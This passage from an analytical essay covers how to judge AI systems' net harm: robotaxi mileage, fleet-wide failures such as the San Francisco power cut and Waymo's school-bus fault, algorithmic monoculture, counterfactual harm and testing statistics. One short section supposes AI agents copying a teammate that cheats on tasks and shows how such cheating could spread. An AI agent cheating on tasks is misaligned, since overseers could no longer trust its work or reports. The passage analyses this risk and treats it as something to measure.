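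In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022), households were given a chauffeur to simulate owning an autonomous vehicle. Their mileage rose by 60% and their number of trips by 25%. Empty trips, such as when the chauffeur ran an errand or took the car home to avoid parking fees, accounted for more than half of the added mileage and 85% of the additional trips. Public transport use fell more than any other kind of travel.

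A 60% increase multiplies miles by 1.6, well below the break-even factor of 3.2. If driverless cars with Waymo's crash rate covered all of these households' miles, crashes would fall by about 50%. But households that had their own car as well as the chauffeur's cut their own driving by only 53%. A household that went from 100 miles to 160 would then still drive 47 miles itself and travel 113 in the driverless car, and crashes would fall by about 17%.

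The experiment was small and short, and a family given a chauffeur for one week may save up errands for that week. It also simulated a privately owned car, whereas a robotaxi passenger pays for each trip and can't send the car home. The 60% figure is therefore a reason for concern about what cheap automation might do, but a poor forecast of the effect of today's fleets.

### Ride-hailing and road deaths

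Ride-hailing put extra cars on the road, but there is good evidence that it reduced deaths. In *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021), the economists Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis used Uber's own records of activity in each census tract, a small area used for population counts. According to NBER's *Ridesharing's Effect on Alcohol-Related US Traffic Fatalities* (2021), their data on deaths ran from 2001 to 2016, so they could check for trends that began before ride-hailing did.

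They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%, with the effect concentrated at night and at weekends. A later version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), estimates that all road deaths fell by 5.4% where ride-hailing operates.

Most previous studies relied on the dates when Uber entered each city. Anderson and Davis found that Uber's availability explained less than 3% of the variation in ride-hailing across tracts. When they used availability instead of actual trips, their results became inconsistent and statistically insignificant. An authority that records only a fleet's launch date could miss a real effect in the same way.

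Deaths probably fell because ride-hailing replaced some very dangerous driving. Drunk drivers are about ten times as likely as sober ones to be involved in a fatal crash. In the invented fleet that cut crashes by 27%, suppose that 2 million of the 40 million car miles it replaced would have had ten times the average crash rate. Crashes without the fleet would then rise from 174 to 247, and the cut would be 48%. Robotaxis would add less of this benefit where Uber already takes people home from bars, because replacing an Uber ride removes no drunk driver from the road.

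### Counting harm per trip, per person or in total

Extra trips have value to the people who take them, and a calculation that treats those trips only as exposure to crash risk leaves that value out. In the Sacramento experiment, mileage rose most sharply, by 137%, among households that had driven least, and by 121% among households with retired people. Elderly and disabled participants said their lives had improved substantially, for example because they could travel at night or without depending on a bus timetable. At the IIHS rates, a household whose mileage rose by 121% would still have 30% fewer crashes if all its miles became driverless.

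The value of travel can be as large as the value of safety. In the later version of their paper, Anderson and Davis valued the lives that ride-hailing saves at $6.8 billion a year, which they judged to be similar in magnitude to the benefit Uber's riders get from the service.

An authority that wants people to travel more, but more safely, could measure harm per trip. This includes harm from the empty miles each trip requires, but doesn't count against the fleet for carrying more people. Harm per resident per year would suit a public health body, because it shows whether the population is safer after everyone has adjusted their travel. A government with a target for the number of people killed or seriously injured has to count the total.

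If only total harm counted, an operator could improve its score by setting fares so high that nobody travelled. But harm per trip leaves out the added risk that extra robotaxi rides pose to cyclists, who gain nothing from them. A reasonable compromise is to count passengers' injuries per trip, because passengers choose the trip and benefit from it, and to count everyone else's injuries in total.

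Authorities can also reduce the extra exposure directly. Harb and colleagues suggest limits or charges on empty trips, with allowances for elderly, disabled and low-income people. Such rules would sacrifice less than a general cap on robotaxi travel, though some empty miles are unavoidable because a car has to reach its passenger. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) argues that the cars' social impact depends on how governments regulate them. The rules would affect many people, since the leading company already provides more than 400,000 trips a week.

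### Consultations that would not have happened

Health chatbots and AI prescribing could induce demand too, because asking a question at midnight is much easier and cheaper for a patient than visiting a doctor. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors make two harmful errors per 1,000 consultations and an AI system makes one. The system handles 30,000 consultations a year, of which 10,000 replace visits to a doctor and 20,000 would not otherwise have happened. It makes 30 harmful errors a year where doctors would have made 20, so the number of errors rises by half even though the error rate is halved.

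The comparison is incomplete because staying at home with an untreated illness can be dangerous, unlike staying off the road. If the additional consultations prevent 15 cases of serious harm from untreated illness, there would have been 35 cases in total without the system, five more than with it. If the consultations are mostly about rashes that would have cleared up anyway, the system increases harm. The consultations may also lead to tests and appointments that carry their own risks.

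A patient who asks a chatbot about the same rash ten times adds ten consultations, which lowers the harm per consultation without making the patient any safer. A trial could avoid this problem by offering access to a random half of a clinic's patients and comparing the health of everyone in the two halves, including those who never used the system. The comparison would account for missed illnesses, unnecessary treatment and the visits the system replaced, without anyone having to guess which consultations the system added.

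## Failures shared across a fleet

Multiplying a harm rate by the amount of activity gives a fleet's average harm, but two fleets with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. In a second fleet of the same size, all the cars fail together on one day in 1,000 and otherwise work perfectly.

| | Cars that fail independently | Cars that fail together |
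|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 365 | 365 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | Practically zero | 69% |
| Failures on the worst day of a typical decade | About 6 | 1,000 |

The 69% is 0.999 multiplied by itself 365 times, once for each day of the year. After three years, a third of such fleets would still have a perfect record.

The second fleet has a common-cause failure, one fault that makes many units fail together. Human drivers sometimes fail together too, as when ice causes dozens of crashes in a morning. But they differ in skill and caution, whereas the cars in a robotaxi fleet typically run the same software and depend on the same maps, mobile network and remote staff.

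Each failure can also be more harmful when many happen at once. If one car stalls each day, it needs a tow truck, but if a thousand stall in one evening, they block the streets that tow trucks and ambulances have to use.

### How much evidence a fleet provides

Analysts discount patients from the same hospital because their outcomes are correlated, and the same formula applies to cars. For m cars whose outcomes have correlation c,

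**Effective sample size = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)c)**

Here c runs from 0, for independent cars, to 1, for cars that always fail together. With 1,000 cars and a c of only 0.01, the effective number is about 91, so a day's data from the whole fleet is as informative about the failure rate as a day's data from 91 independent cars. A confidence interval that ignores the correlation is about 3.3 times too narrow. Adding cars hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/c, which is 100 here and 1 if the cars always fail together.

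An analyst has to estimate c from past failures, so the formula can't account for a trigger that hasn't yet occurred. Suppose each of 1,000 cars fails independently once in 1,000 days, and a citywide power cut, which happens about once in ten years, also stops them all. The true correlation is about 0.21, so the fleet counts as fewer than five independent cars. But the first year has a 90% chance of passing without a power cut. Data from such a year would show almost no correlation, and the analyst would count all 1,000 cars as independent.

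Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warned that events of this kind could invalidate forecasts that assume random, independent failures. Their examples included a faulty software update, an overloaded mobile network and a large power cut that affects traffic signals.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed some responses.

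A backlog of requests to remote staff can delay many cars at once, even when their software is working normally. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour and usually receive 300, so cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises the number to 1,500, there will be 900 unanswered requests after an hour, and a car that sends a new one will wait 90 minutes. Stalled cars can also trap each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one before another could move.

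Waymo told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that people had to move.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. They received 40% more 911 calls than usual that day.

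A crash-rate comparison would record none of this, because it doesn't count stationary cars that hit nothing or patients whose condition worsens while they wait for an ambulance. Such harm belongs in S, the term for harm to others in the net effect, but it is hard to measure. The filing doesn't include the outcome for the ambulance's patient. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the records miss many more, because staff were dealing with the emergency, and it cautions that the cars' effects are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

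Testing one car at a dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because a single request gets a quick answer. An authority would have had to find out how long answers took when hundreds of cars sent requests in the same hour. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to go further and require proof that fleets can cope with an earthquake. San Francisco wants operators to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with city agencies.

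Crowds can also strand a fleet. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. According to Caixin Global (2026), police attributed this to a suspected system failure and said nobody was injured. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

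*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Stopping may be safer than continuing when one car is faulty, but this rule stopped 80 to 100 cars on ring roads and other main routes, and other vehicles rear-ended several of them. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, unable to get help through the car's emergency button or phone.

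A comparison of all crashes would include the rear-end collisions, but one of injury crashes alone would not. Neither would include the stranded passengers or the traffic jams.

If the commentary is right about the cause, an authority could have found this weakness before launch by disconnecting a single car on a test track. All the cars followed the same rule, so one test would have shown how the whole fleet would respond. A draft Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated vehicles to handle a lost connection with their onboard systems. Baidu had not resumed its Wuhan service by 9 July. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China began authorising robotaxis again later that month, after a suspension of several months.

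### School buses and the shared fix

Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, so a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, lists 3,067 affected vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect.

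In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) based on one media report. It judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. One robotaxi's mistake was good evidence about the rest of the fleet, much better than one human driver's mistake would have been about other drivers.

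Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September, when the release was in wide use, and mid-November, when Waymo finished replacing it. The fault put children at risk but added nothing to Waymo's crash rate over that distance.

When cars share a system, a single correction, if it works, can also remove a fault from the whole fleet almost as quickly as the fault arrived. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, faster than any authority could change the habits of that many human drivers.

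However, in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this correction had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it was fully installed (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident with a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Correcting the software's predictions can't prevent this kind of human error.

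Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are a weak standard here. An authority could still measure how often human drivers pass stopped school buses illegally, because some buses carry cameras that record every violation. Comparing violations per encounter with a stopped bus for Waymos and human drivers would show a difference that does not appear in crash rates.

### Closed freeway lanes

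A fix also fell short on freeways. California restricted Waymo's freeway service in May 2026 after the company's cars entered construction zones. Waymo made changes, then gradually restored the service from late July. On 5 November three Waymos drove into the same closed section of freeway south of San Francisco. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash-rate comparison either.

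Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities. An operator with central control can withdraw a whole fleet from a dangerous setting before it knows how to fix the problem, which nobody can do with human drivers.

At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fleet's size lets us estimate how bad a shared failure would have to be to cancel Waymo's safety benefit so far. The company's figures up to June 2026 imply about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and about 55 fewer serious crashes. A faulty update would cancel the reduction in injury crashes if it caused such crashes in 19% of the cars before Waymo could withdraw it, and the reduction in serious crashes if it caused those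 in only 1.2%.

None of the events reported so far came close to either level. But the second calculation shows why an authority shouldn't treat a record of very few serious crashes as proof that a rare shared failure won't happen. Installing updates in stages reduces the danger, provided somebody notices the fault in time. Waymo's August release took until mid-September to reach most of the fleet, and the first known school-bus incident came after that.

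### Many decision-makers using one model

Shared faults can also affect decisions about people, as when many employers screen applicants with the same model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of qualified applicants are rejected by all three. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the figure is 10%. An authority that checked each employer separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

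*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed rate at which all decision-makers fail the same person by the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. In the example, the result is 100. The paper found that sharing training data reliably made such failures more likely. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, because the method of adaptation made a large difference. A shared foundation model is therefore a reason to measure shared errors, but it doesn't establish how large they are.

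Human recruiters share prejudices and look for the same qualifications, so some applicants would be rejected everywhere even without AI. The counterfactual baseline for an authorisation is therefore the rate at which applicants are rejected everywhere now, not the rate expected if recruiters decided independently.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a model can do damage even without an unusual trigger. In the paper's model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool, each using either a common algorithm or its own human evaluator. The algorithm can be more accurate than either evaluator, and each firm can do better by using it whatever the other does, yet the two hires can still be worse on average than if both firms had used people. This is because the second firm to hire has no new information to correct the shared ranking's mistakes.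 A trial in one firm could therefore show a real improvement that shrinks or reverses once every firm adopts the system.

### Agents that influence each other

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could also start to fail together after launch if they copy each other. For example, an agent that sees a teammate cheat on a task and get away with it might cheat too.

Cheating could spread quickly even if only some agents copy their neighbours. Suppose 2% of agents cheat at first, which is the rate a developer would report after testing agents one at a time. If each agent has eight neighbours chosen at random, about 15% of agents have at least one neighbour that cheats. If 40% of that group and 2% of the rest go on to cheat, the overall rate rises to 8%, and nearly half of all agents then have a cheating neighbour.

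Using several agents to check each other's work may help less than expected. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1%, but two copies with identical blind spots still miss 10%. Agents might also check less carefully if each relies on the others to catch mistakes, a problem known in human groups as diffusion of responsibility. An authority would therefore need the error rate of the whole team, which can't be calculated from tests of one agent.

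Separating agents more isn't always safer. Agents with no common fault could still exhaust a resource their users share, even if each serves its own user well. A single agent serving everybody could balance the users' needs, but a fault in that agent would affect all the users at once.

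## Average benefit and harm to particular people

An AI system can reduce total harm and still harm people who would otherwise have been safe. A driverless fleet might prevent 100 injuries but cause 20 others, and the 20 people injured may not be among the 100 who would have been hurt without it.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. By this definition, deploying an AI system harms anyone who is worse off than they would have been without the system.

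Average results can hide harm to particular people. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, which gives the same survival rate. But half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first treatment harms nobody.

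### What a trial shows about individuals

Suppose 10% of people have a bad outcome without a system and 8% have one with it. Among 1,000 people, these results fit two extreme cases and everything in between:

| | Nobody is worse off | As many as possible are worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome either way | 80 | 0 |
| Bad outcome only without the system | 20 | 100 |
| Bad outcome only with the system | 0 | 80 |
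| No bad outcome either way | 900 | 820 |

Even a perfect randomised trial would give the same result in both cases, because each participant is observed only with the system or only without it. Adding participants would make the estimates of 10% and 8% more precise but wouldn't show how the two groups overlap.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the general limits. If p0 is the share of people with a bad outcome without the system and p1 is the share with it, then

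**max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share made worse off ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)**

Here the share made worse off is between 0% and 8%. The share made better off is always two percentage points larger (p0 − p1), so it is between 2% and 10%.

The same reasoning applies to Waymo's figures, which imply 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If that benchmark is right, the fleet caused between 0 and 183 injury crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and prevented between 841 and 1,024. The number it caused is probably near 183, because a crash depends on split-second timing. Human drivers making the same trips would have had more crashes, but would seldom have injured the same people. A rule against making any individual worse off would therefore prohibit almost any change to traffic, including a new bus route. In cancer screening, the number of harms caused by using AI may be nearer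 the bottom of its range, since a tumour that is hard to see with AI is often hard to see without it.

### Using people's own choices

Mueller and Pearl show that records of what people choose for themselves can narrow the range. In their invented drug trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it. When men can choose, 70% take the drug, and 70% of all men survive.

At least 21% of men therefore survive when they can choose but would die if everyone had to take the drug. These must be men who avoid the drug, since compulsion changes nothing for those who take it anyway. The drug can't kill more than 21% of men who would otherwise live, because only 21% survive untreated. So it harms exactly 21% of men, whereas the trial alone allowed anything from 0 to 21%. Women have almost identical trial results, but data on their choices show that the drug harms none of them. The method assumes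 that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that the drug has the same effect on a patient whether or not they chose it.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that averages can reveal the same danger if the analyst uses the same data. Of the men who avoid the drug, 70% survive without it. The men who choose it account for the whole 49% survival rate in the trial, so none of the avoiders would survive if they took it. Comparing these averages among the avoiders is enough to show that they shouldn't take the drug. The *Rejoinder* proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment does harm. This gives an authority reason to look for recognisable groups whose average outcome gets worse.

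### Should policy give individual harm extra weight?

Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty of λ times the expected harm from an action's expected benefit. With λ set at 2, each person made worse off counts as much as three people made better off. The drug raises men's survival by 28 percentage points, so it would pass only if it harmed fewer than 14% of them. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that the trial alone can't show whether it does. For the system that cuts bad outcomes from 10% to 8%, the limit would be 1%, and again a trial couldn't show whether the system met it.

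Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that if policy-makers give individual harm extra weight, more people will generally die. In the drug example, an authority that had to give the drug to all men or none would refuse it if λ were 2, and 28 more men in every 100 would die. Nobody could check the decision against individual cases, because we can't know what difference a treatment made to a patient even after seeing the outcome, as Dawid and Senn (2023) note in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*.

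Sarvet and Stensrud don't endorse either approach, but their objection applies strongly to authorisation, because an authority needs to justify its decisions with evidence that others can check. Individual harm matters more in deciding whether to compensate someone after a crash.

### Two hard cases for the definition

The simple definition has trouble when another cause would have produced the same harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by the simple definition the heart attack didn't harm him. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian doesn't harm them if a speeding driver would have hit them a second later. Beckers and colleagues avoid this conclusion by holding fixed that the second cause never took effect, then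 asking whether the first cause left the person below a default level of wellbeing.

Their own driving example is harder. A car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. Instead of alerting him, it steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. On their account the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that doing nothing would have been worse. Bob can reply that he would have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him. Whether the car harmed Bob depends on which alternatives the analyst includes.

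The simple definition works well for estimating the net effect of a deployment. If the speeding driver would have caused the same injury, the robotaxi did not increase the total harm, even if a court would rightly blame its operator.

Under a counterfactual comparison, a failure to help can also count as harm. If Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs and then keeps them, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say that she harmed him. Beckers and colleagues describe a medical case in which an AI system that is more accurate than humans overall misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with the likely result of using a human reader, who would probably have found the tumour, while the hospital compares it with other results of its policy of using the more accurate system.

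Both papers deal with such cases by choosing a default. Richens and colleagues use an action, such as standard care, and Beckers and colleagues use a level of wellbeing. The default works much like a comparator. The AI system harmed the patient if the default is a human reader, but not if it is no screening at all.

Neither solution is entirely satisfactory. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction would count as having done no harm, because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition finds harm in some harmless actions and is impractical to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues also quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who would abandon the concept of harm as "a Frankensteinian jumble". An authority can avoid much of the dispute by reporting which groups do better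 or worse than a stated comparator and leaving the courts to decide who is to blame.

### When one group bears another's risk

A risk transfer is a fall in total harm that leaves some group worse off. Koopman and Widen argue that net risk is too weak a test for automated vehicles, partly because it permits such transfers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test of net risk adds up harm regardless of who suffers it or what caused it.
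2. A fleet can therefore pass while making one group less safe. They cite an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.
3. A fleet can also pass while driving in ways that would be negligent in a human. For example, pedestrian deaths might fall by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign.
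4. The public is unlikely to accept either outcome, and the law doesn't excuse negligence because of a good overall record.
5. A fall in net risk is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Vehicles should also transfer no net risk to vulnerable groups and almost never drive negligently.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the fourth. Its claim about the public is a prediction, which Koopman and Widen support mainly with hypothetical cases. Its legal claim is stronger. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". But this concerns liability for a particular death, not whether to permit the fleet. A court could hold the manufacturer liable for every stop-sign death while the fleet continued to prevent nine in ten pedestrian deaths.

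The stop-sign case also doesn't transfer risk to pedestrians, because they are much safer as a group. The obvious response is to correct the fault, as Tesla had to do in 2022 when it recalled cars that didn't come to a complete stop at stop signs.

Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report on ethics, which recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. The main objection is that giving every group a veto could block large gains. In Goodall's example, the veto would prevent a net saving of 900 lives. Groups can also be narrowed until one of them faces more risk, for instance from cyclists to older cyclists to older cyclists at night. If every group had only one member, almost no system could pass. Koopman and Widen accept that limiting risk transfer may reduce the technology's safety benefit.

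Pedestrians who never use self-driving cars have a particularly strong complaint, because they bear more risk and get little in return. But many people both walk and ride in the cars. If someone's annual risk of death rises by one in a million on foot and falls by ten in a million as a passenger, they are safer overall.

An authority could reserve the veto for a few groups that benefit little from the system, and try restrictions before refusing permission. Suppose a tenth of the roads in Goodall's example account for 80 of the 100 additional pedestrian deaths and 100 of the 1,000 occupant lives saved. Keeping the fleet off those roads would reduce the net saving from 900 lives to 880, but it would also reduce the additional pedestrian deaths from 100 to 20.

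### Principle 6 of the British draft

Principle 6 of Britain's draft safety principles says self-driving vehicles should "improve road safety in Great Britain for all". This includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users, and "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 adds that vehicles should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision. It mentions pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

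The Department for Transport explains that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, and reports that most respondents to its call for evidence supported a principle on fairness. But Principle 6 is weaker than this explanation, because it rules out only a disproportionate increase in a group's risk. It gives no way to decide whether, say, 5% more cyclist deaths would be disproportionate if total deaths halved. It also allows a group's risk to fall by much less than everyone else's.

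The principle also doesn't give any group a veto. The transport secretary must have particular regard to it, but could still authorise a vehicle that increased one group's risk. This allows large gains that a strict veto would block, but cyclists can't tell in advance how much extra risk a minister might accept on their behalf.

### Cyclists and pedestrians in the crash data

An authority needs evidence about each group whatever rule it adopts, and the two main sources on Waymo give very different results for cyclists. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS counted crashes that people would probably report, while Waymo counts injury crashes over a longer period.

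| Road user | IIHS: Waymo crashes | IIHS: rate ratio (95% interval) | Waymo: injury crashes | Waymo: expected with human drivers | Waymo: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) | 8 | 43 | 82% |

A ratio of 1.19 means that Waymo had 19% more cyclist crashes per mile than human drivers. But human drivers would have had about 2.5 such crashes over the same distance, so one fewer Waymo crash would have brought the ratio down to 0.79. Teoh and colleagues also warn that company reports are more likely than police records to include very minor contacts with cyclists and pedestrians, which makes Waymo look worse.

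Waymo's figures cover more than five times as many miles as the IIHS study. Its nine cyclist crashes represent a reduction of roughly 74% to 94%, allowing for chance in the count. But this depends heavily on the benchmark, because Waymo's benchmark crash rate for human drivers with cyclists is nearly five times the IIHS rate. Against the IIHS rate, the nine crashes would be only about 34% fewer than expected, with a range from 70% fewer to 25% more. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes would still be about 69% fewer, with a range of 37% to 88%.

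This is a harsh test for Waymo, because the IIHS human rate leaves out unreported crashes and includes suburbs, where people probably walk and cycle less. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for pedestrians is still convincing. The evidence for cyclists is convincing only if Waymo's benchmark is more accurate than the IIHS rate, as it probably is for the dense districts where the fleet often drives.

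### Why small groups need so many miles

The precision of these comparisons depends mainly on how many crashes the fleet has had. With n crashes, the 95% interval runs approximately from the rate ratio divided by e^(1.96/√n) to the rate ratio multiplied by the same factor. The factor is about 1.3 for the 64 Waymo crashes in the whole IIHS study, but 3.1 for three cyclist crashes. At 0.06 cyclist crashes per million miles, the fleet would have 64 after about 1.1 billion miles.

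Waymo explains on its website that most of the uncertainty comes from its fleet's small number of crashes, so more data on human drivers would hardly help. Even after 271.3 million miles, Waymo can't show a statistically significant reduction in head-on crashes that set off an airbag. It has had nine, compared with 13 expected.

Failing to find a significant increase is therefore weak evidence that a small group is safe. An authority could instead require an operator to rule out an increase above a stated margin, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did with its 20% limit. The cyclist result would easily meet a 20% limit on Waymo's benchmark but narrowly miss it on the IIHS rate, where the range extends to 25% more crashes.

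Testing many groups makes it more likely that at least one will appear to be harmed by chance. Suppose an authority tests 20 groups, the fleet has changed nobody's risk, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each test would reduce that to about 5%, but it would make real increases harder to detect, especially for groups with few crashes.

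An authority can limit both problems by naming a few groups before it sees the data, and the list in Principle 7 is a reasonable start. If another group appears to be at greater risk, the authority can investigate that group's crashes individually and test the pattern on the following year's data.

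## How much testing can show before launch

Even Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show a statistically significant reduction in some kinds of crash, and a developer applying for its first authorisation has usually driven far fewer. How much its tests can show depends mainly on how rare the harm is and how much safer the system is than its comparator.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An analyst can rule out any value of p that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is therefore the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

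**95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

By the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but they don't show that it is zero.

For driving, each mile can count as a trial. In their comparison of Waymo with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving. That is 0.022 involvements per million miles, or one every 45 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher.

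Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles the study covers. Human drivers would have had 1.1 on average over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Kalra and Paddock apply the same rule in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) and get 275 million miles. Their baseline of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is lower because they count deaths on all American roads. Teoh and colleagues count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on urban streets, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice.

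Requiring a clean record would also reject many fleets that are safer than human drivers. Over 136 million miles, a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would have 1.5 on average, and only a 22% chance of having none. Even a fleet 90% safer than human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. The authority could allow one fatal crash, but the fleet would then have to drive about 215 million miles to give the same confidence.

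The rule applies to chatbots too. To show that a harmful failure occurs in no more than one conversation in a million, a developer needs about three million test conversations without a failure. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100 failures a day. A developer who tested only 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures at that rate, but the same result would be compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day.

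*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures in use from 9,000 responses per model, obtained by repeating only 90 prompts 100 times each. Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's answers to it vary, but not how the model would answer a prompt nobody tried, so the responses are not 9,000 independent trials of what users will ask. The forecast number of failures also depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses, while Gemma produced almost none but more often failed to refuse.

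### Detecting an improvement

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%.

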